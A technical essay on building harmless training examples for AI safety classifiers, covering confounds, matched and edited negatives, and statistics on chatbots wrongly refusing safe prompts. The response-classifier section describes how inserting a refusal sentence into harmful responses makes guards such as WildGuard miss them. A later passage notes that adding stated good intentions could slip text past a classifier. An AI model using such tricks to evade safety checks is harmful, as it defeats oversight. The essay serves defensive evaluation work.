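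Even within one register, classifiers with the same false alarm rate can differ in how arbitrary their decisions are. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 100 harmless requests, each written in six ways. The first flags all six versions of five requests, and the second flags one version each of thirty requests. Both flag 30 of the 600 texts, or 5%, but the second gives inconsistent results for 30% of the requests. Its errors depend on wording, while the first classifier's errors are more likely to concern subject matter or policy.

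Anonto and colleagues built a prompt collection called ParaGuard. They took 2,000 prompts from three over-flagging benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each, changing the vocabulary, the register or the alarming words. After filtering, about 10,000 prompts remained. The chatbots Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of them. By the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent with its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

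That contrast is probably too sharp. The measure compares each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted ones, using differences in how the chatbot processes their words. It counts a refusal as seriously inconsistent above a score of 0.75, and the two chatbots' average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, so the results depend heavily on the cutoff. Automatic filters also selected prompts with middling safety scores, so some may be harmful. Counting how many requests receive mixed verdicts, as in the example above, would be easier to interpret.

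### Errors with other causes

The benchmark results show that guards over-flag, but not that instruction data is the cause. Some errors come from the policy. Qwen3Guard has a "Controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which Lin and colleagues counted as unsafe, so some of its false alarms reflect that choice. The same problem affects the OR-Bench prompts that people judged harmful. An operator can estimate how many errors to expect from the policy by having two reviewers label the same texts independently. Where they disagree, the policy may need a clearer rule before an error can be attributed to the classifier.

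The format of the input can also cause errors. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. A benign class made of ordinary instruction records could make such false alarms more likely. But the rates barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and responses, so the template may matter more than the data.

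To find out which errors come from the benign class, a developer can retrain the classifier with the same violations and settings but replace some of the instruction data with reviewed harmless posts. If the false alarms on slang disappear while recall stays about the same, the benign class caused them. The comparison requires training each version with several random seeds.

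## Building benign examples that match the violations

A few thousand well-chosen examples can weaken a confound without replacing the whole benign class. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", because "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. For each identity term with a strong imbalance, they added harmless texts containing the term until the share of toxic texts among those containing it was no higher than in the whole dataset. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so they did this separately for each range of lengths. They needed 4,620 added texts in total.

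The new texts came from Wikipedia articles, which Dixon and colleagues assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 and found that 99.5% were. They also trained a control version with 4,620 random article texts, and trained every version ten times.

| | Original data | Random texts added | Matched texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on test phrases with identity terms | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
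| Change in how much false-positive rates differ between terms | | +5% | −29% |

An equal number of random texts from the same source as the matched ones didn't help. Adding a second instruction dataset to the benign class may likewise do little to reduce a confound, because the new examples need to contain whatever currently appears mostly in violations.

Articles and comments differ in register, so the classifier could have learned only that "gay" is harmless in encyclopaedic prose. The test phrases were short statements such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", which suggests that the benefit extended beyond encyclopaedic prose. However, these phrases came from templates. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later introduced a large test set of real comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

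### Harmless posts from the same platform

The most direct source of matched negatives is the platform where the violations appeared. A developer draws a random sample of posts from the same weeks as the violations, masks personal details, and has reviewers label the posts under the policy. For each violation, the developer picks a harmless post of similar length on the same topic, ideally from the same thread. The register will probably be similar too, because the same community wrote both.

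The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's moderation model. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained three versions. The first used about 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third added a further 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic. They tested all three on that traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 is perfect.

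| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus own traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

OpenAI's traffic supplied both harmful and harmless texts, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the benign class. One of the model's errors looks like a source confound. It gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of the hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets. Markov and colleagues advise using public data to get started, but warn that it can hurt performance once a developer has enough labelled traffic.

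They also looked for the words responsible for each verdict by deleting parts of flagged training texts while keeping the score above 0.8. This shortened the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were harmful in themselves, and the rest included full stops and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised. A developer can use the same method to decide which features need harmless counterexamples.

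Collecting ordinary harmless texts takes little extra work when reviewers are already looking for violations. Only 3.4% of the random texts in OpenAI's traffic broke any rule, so reviewing 10,000 such texts would produce about 9,660 benign examples. Harmless texts that come close to being violations are scarcer. To find more of them, Markov and colleagues combined a random sample with texts that the current model scored highly or close to 0.5. About 60% of the selected texts were safe, and the model had presumably flagged or nearly flagged many of those. Without the random sample, the benign class would consist mostly of an older model's mistakes.

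Matching can introduce new confounds. If the violations date from last year and the harmless posts from this month, the names of new games will predict the label. A few prolific accounts can have the same effect, as Arango and colleagues found with hateful tweets.

Reviewers also make mistakes. To find these mistakes, Markov and colleagues split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They audited a sample of the examples where the model and the label disagreed, and relabelled all such examples if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled.

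### Turning a violation into a harmless post

When the platform has too few harmless posts near the boundary, a developer can write them by editing violations. The original example was "@dani_k lol ur pathetic, everyone in this thread is laughing at u. log off and dont come back". Changing a few words gives:

"@dani_k lol ur hilarious, everyone in this thread is laughing with u. log off and dont miss dinner"

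The new post keeps the length and style of the original. But if every edit turns an insult into praise, the classifier can learn to flag anything that isn't a compliment. A second edit keeps the insulting word and changes its target:

"@dani_k lol my aim is pathetic, everyone in this thread is laughing. log on and dont hold back"

This is also eighteen words long, and "pathetic" now appears under both labels. Suppose a developer edits 1,000 violations in these ways and repeats the length and word checks. In this made-up example, the spread of lengths is the same as in the earlier calculation, and the figures in brackets are the AUC from each feature alone.

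| | Median length | User handle | Insulting word | Word of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 15 words | 60% | 80% | 4% |
| Instruction data | 60 words (0.89) | 0% (0.80) | 0% (0.90) | 2% (0.51) |
| Praise edits only | 15 words (0.50) | 60% (0.50) | 5% (0.88) | 72% (0.84) |
| Half praise, half new target | 15 words (0.50) | 60% (0.50) | 42.5% (0.69) | 38% (0.67) |

The praise edits remove the signals from length and handles but create a new signal that the instruction data didn't have. Mixing the two kinds of edit weakens this new signal. The insulting word should keep some predictive value, since insults are more common in harassment.

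Markov and colleagues used the same idea with templates. An early version of their model classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. They wrote sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. Neither the adjective nor the word "black" could then predict the label alone. Adding this synthetic data raised the hate score from 0.417 to 0.551 but lowered the graphic violence score from 0.165 to 0.093, so examples written for one category can hurt performance on another.

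### When a model does the editing

Editing by hand is slow, and a language model asked to make the same edit might produce:

"Haha @dani_k, you're hilarious! Everyone in this thread is laughing with you. Log off and don't miss dinner!"

The post still has eighteen words, so it passes the length check, but the model has added capitals, apostrophes and exclamation marks. If 90% of the machine-written posts start with a capital letter and 30% of the violations do, that feature alone has an AUC of 0.80. The benign class is again recognisable by its source, which is now the editing model.

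A developer can reject edits that change anything except the harmful words, and rerun the formatting and function-word checks on those that remain. The developer can also have the model rewrite some of the violations without removing the harm, so that its style appears under both labels. Some models will refuse the request or soften the text, and a softened insult still labelled "harmful" is a labelling error.

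Labels for machine-written examples need checking. Markov and colleagues generated synthetic examples, twice as many as their labelled ones, and automatically labelled each as harmful or safe according to which kind of text they had asked for. Training on these examples made the model worse.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 100,000 examples, is the largest collection of edited pairs. Kang and colleagues extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, including those of Reddit, Discord and Instagram. They prompted a language model with weak safety training to write texts in the platform's format that broke a given rule. They then used a second prompt to get a harmless version with minimal changes and no disclaimers, which kept the sensitive subject but gave it a purpose such as education, defence or satire.

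These pairs are difficult for existing guards. On posts in the style of Instagram and X, WildGuard had a recall of 85.1% and an F1 of 76.0. Because the benchmark has about as many harmless texts as harmful ones, those figures imply that WildGuard flagged roughly 39% of the harmless ones. Flagging every post would give an F1 of 66.7, and only six of the 19 guards beat that. Some of the low scores reflect differences in policy, since the platforms' rules cover things like spam and impersonation that many guards do not check for.

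Kang and colleagues used the pairs only to test guards, so their results don't show that training on such pairs helps. A developer who tried it would need to check whether the harmless versions keep stating good intentions, such as raising awareness or educating people. If they do, a classifier can learn to pass any text that mentions these aims, and people who want to evade it can easily add the words.

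### Harmless requests that look dangerous

The missing examples for a classifier that screens requests to an assistant are harmless prompts with alarming words or suspicious phrasing. WildJailbreak, a large training dataset, includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests and others that imitate the elaborate style of jailbreaks.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer set, FakeHarm. A language model wrote short prompts of 18 types, including words with two meanings, violent figures of speech and questions about historical events. WildGuard removed prompts that it classified as harmful, and a second check removed those that the chatbot in training refused to answer. Of 12,175 prompts, 11,955 remained.

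The set is easy to produce but narrow. Words with two meanings and figures of speech make up nearly half of it, while eleven of the types have 110 prompts or fewer each. WildGuard rejected only 1.3% of the prompts as harmful, so most were easy for an existing guard model. As with other filtered sets, filtering probably removed the prompts most likely to cause false alarms.

López-Ávila and colleagues used the data to train a chatbot to refuse requests for political persuasion, so their results are indirect evidence about classifiers. Training on refusals alone raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that the chatbot refused from 2% to as much as 74%. Adding FakeHarm sharply reduced that share. The effect on safety is unclear because the main text describes a fall in unsafe answers, while a chart caption describes a rise from near zero.

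They also made pairs of prompts on the same political topic, one asking for information and the other for persuasion. Adding 4,986 of the harmless prompts to the training data cut wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but the share of harmful prompts the chatbot failed to refuse rose from 8.1% to 12.3%. That trade-off seems good for a civics tutor, but probably not for a filter against bomb-making instructions.

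Part of that gain may come from grammar. In both example pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless prompt is a question, such as what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one is a command to argue for something. A model could learn to answer questions and refuse commands. The new pairs wouldn't reveal this, because the same generator wrote them. Turning half the harmless questions into commands ("Explain the role of ...") and half the harmful commands into questions would remove this grammatical difference.

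Examples this close to the boundary are also hard to label. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuard's training data for which a group of classifiers gave uncertain results. The new labels matched the originals for only 72% of prompts. Where several people labelled the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers should therefore plan for at least two reviewers per borderline example.

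### Safe responses that do more than refuse

For response classifiers, the equivalent problem is a harmless class full of plain refusals. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh and Varshney, 2025) describes a dataset of 34,248 interactions between people and language models, built with human annotation and a jury of several models. The 5,200 varied safe responses described earlier all came from one model, Gemma-2-27B.

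Feng and colleagues tested whether guards trained on this data depend less on refusal language. They inserted a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" at the start of harmful responses. As a control, they inserted sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris." The last two columns give the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of three inserted sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

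| Guard | Training data | Caught before insertion | Changed by a refusal | Changed by a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

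Adding a refusal sentence made WildGuard miss more than half of the harmful responses it had previously caught. Refusals affected the guards trained on Aegis data only slightly more than the control sentences did. This fits the idea that varied safe responses help, but the guards also differ in their base models and the rest of their training data. A fair test would be to train the same guard with and without the 5,200 responses.

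If Gemma wrote few or none of the harmful responses, its style becomes a new cue for the harmless label. Using several models to write the responses for both labels would reduce this risk. The added examples also don't include the missing combination, a response that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful content. A developer can create such examples by inserting refusals into harmful training responses, as Feng and colleagues did for their test, and keeping the "harmful" label.

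### Giving every source both labels

A developer can also add the missing label to each source, matching each collection of violations with harmless texts from the same place and each instruction dataset with harmful requests in its own style. PromptShield adds such harmful requests for Alpaca and Dolly. If a source can supply only one label, the developer can cap its share of the data or leave it out.

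Format can be balanced in the same way. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from four safety datasets that each contain both labels. A language model rewrote the cases as longer conversations and as records of one or more AI agents at work, so harmful and harmless cases went through the same process. The researchers then trained a small Qwen3Guard model to give different versions of a case similar internal representations. F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, and fell by 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard was built for prompts and responses, so some of the gain probably comes simply from training it on agent records.

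Having one model write the answers under both labels may also help. López-Ávila and colleagues first trained their chatbot on refusals it had written and ordinary answers written by another model. When they replaced the ordinary answers with the chatbot's own, wrongful refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. They had also checked the new answers for refusals, so the change of author may not fully explain the drop. Rewriting all of a classifier's training data with one model won't hide the sources completely, since Mansour and Heckel could still identify the sources of many rewritten texts.

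Benign examples can match violations even more closely when the guard reads a written policy, because the same text can be harmful under one policy and harmless under another. An advert for a used air rifle might break one forum's rules and follow another's. If the training data pairs the advert with each set of rules, the advert alone can't predict the label. Such pairs seem necessary, because the guard Sadhu and colleagues tested barely changed its verdict when they reversed the relevant policy clause.

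Classifiers that read a policy also depend on their training data. Pham and colleagues report that PolicyGuard-4B, which was trained to detect policy violations, did well on its own policy benchmark but failed on agent records.

### Instruction data as unlabelled data

Positive-unlabelled learning takes a different approach. It uses violations as the labelled class and makes no claim that the remaining texts are harmless. If a share π of the texts a classifier will meet are violations, its expected loss is

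R = π · E₊[ℓ(harmful)] + (1 − π) · E₋[ℓ(benign)]

E₊ and E₋ are averages over violations and benign texts, and ℓ(harmful) is the penalty for the classifier's output when the correct answer is "harmful". Without benign labels, the developer can't calculate the second term. But if the unlabelled texts are a mixture of violations and benign texts in the same proportions, their average loss E_u satisfies

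E_u[ℓ(benign)] = π · E₊[ℓ(benign)] + (1 − π) · E₋[ℓ(benign)]

Substituting this into the first equation gives a formula that needs no benign labels:

R = π · E₊[ℓ(harmful)] + E_u[ℓ(benign)] − π · E₊[ℓ(benign)]

The derivation assumes that violations hidden in the unlabelled data resemble the labelled ones. This assumption fails when the labelled violations are forum posts and the unlabelled data is Alpaca, which contains no forum posts. If the developer sets π to 2% and counts each error as a loss of 1, a classifier that flags every forum post and no Alpaca text has an estimated loss of 0 + 0 − 0.02 = −0.02, although a real error rate cannot be negative. A perfect harm detector, which also flags the one in 10,000 Alpaca texts that is harmful, gets −0.0199, so minimising the estimated loss slightly favours the classifier that only detects where a text came from.

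If π is set to the rate of violations in Alpaca, about 0.01%, the correction has almost no effect. In 2017, Ryuichi Kiryo and colleagues proposed a version of the correction that keeps the estimated loss on benign texts from going below zero, but it can't supply the missing harmless posts.

The method suits unreviewed posts from the same platform much better, since they share the violations' register. The assumption still fails to some extent because people tend to report open abuse, so the moderation log probably contains too few quiet threats. The formula then treats most of the quiet threats left in the unlabelled posts as benign. The developer also needs a reviewed random sample to estimate π, and can add the harmless posts in that sample directly to the benign class.

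Unlabelled traffic can also help train a model to represent public and production data similarly. Markov and colleagues did this with 100,000 unlabelled texts. It raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when they had only public labels, but added just 0.011 when the training data included labelled traffic.

### Why some instruction data should stay

Most of what people send to an assistant is ordinary, and instruction data covers a wide range of ordinary requests with reliable labels. A training set of only violations and near-misses might contain no recipe requests or maths problems, and even a 1% false-positive rate on such requests would produce many false alarms. Instruction data therefore belongs in the benign class for a classifier deployed on assistant prompts. The case is much weaker for a forum, where users rarely post requests like these.

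Instruction data does the most damage when it makes up the whole benign class. The two-feature classifier in the earlier worked example flagged every harmless text that wasn't a command, because 90% of its benign examples were commands. Suppose a developer replaces some of the instruction data with reviewed posts, and only 10% of those posts are commands, the same share as among the violations. Once the posts make up slightly more than a ninth of the benign class, the classifier's verdict depends only on the harm cue. A real classifier can combine many more clues and would probably need a larger share, although Dixon and colleagues got a measurable benefit from additions of less than 4%.

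No published experiment appears to vary the share of instruction data while keeping the violations fixed. López-Ávila and colleagues come fairly close. Their chatbot produced fewer wrongful refusals and fewer unsafe answers with FakeHarm than with a set of ordinary answered requests, but FakeHarm was more than twice as large. Using both sets reduced wrongful refusals further but led to more unsafe answers than FakeHarm alone.

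A developer could extend the retraining comparison described earlier by keeping the size of the benign class fixed and training versions with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% instruction data. The rest would be reviewed posts or harmless requests that look dangerous, depending on where the classifier will be used. The developer would need to set each version's threshold to give the same recall on new violations, then measure false-positive rates separately for ordinary requests, reviewed posts and harmless requests that look dangerous, all from sources left out of training. The best share of instruction data will depend on how common each kind of text is in the classifier's traffic.
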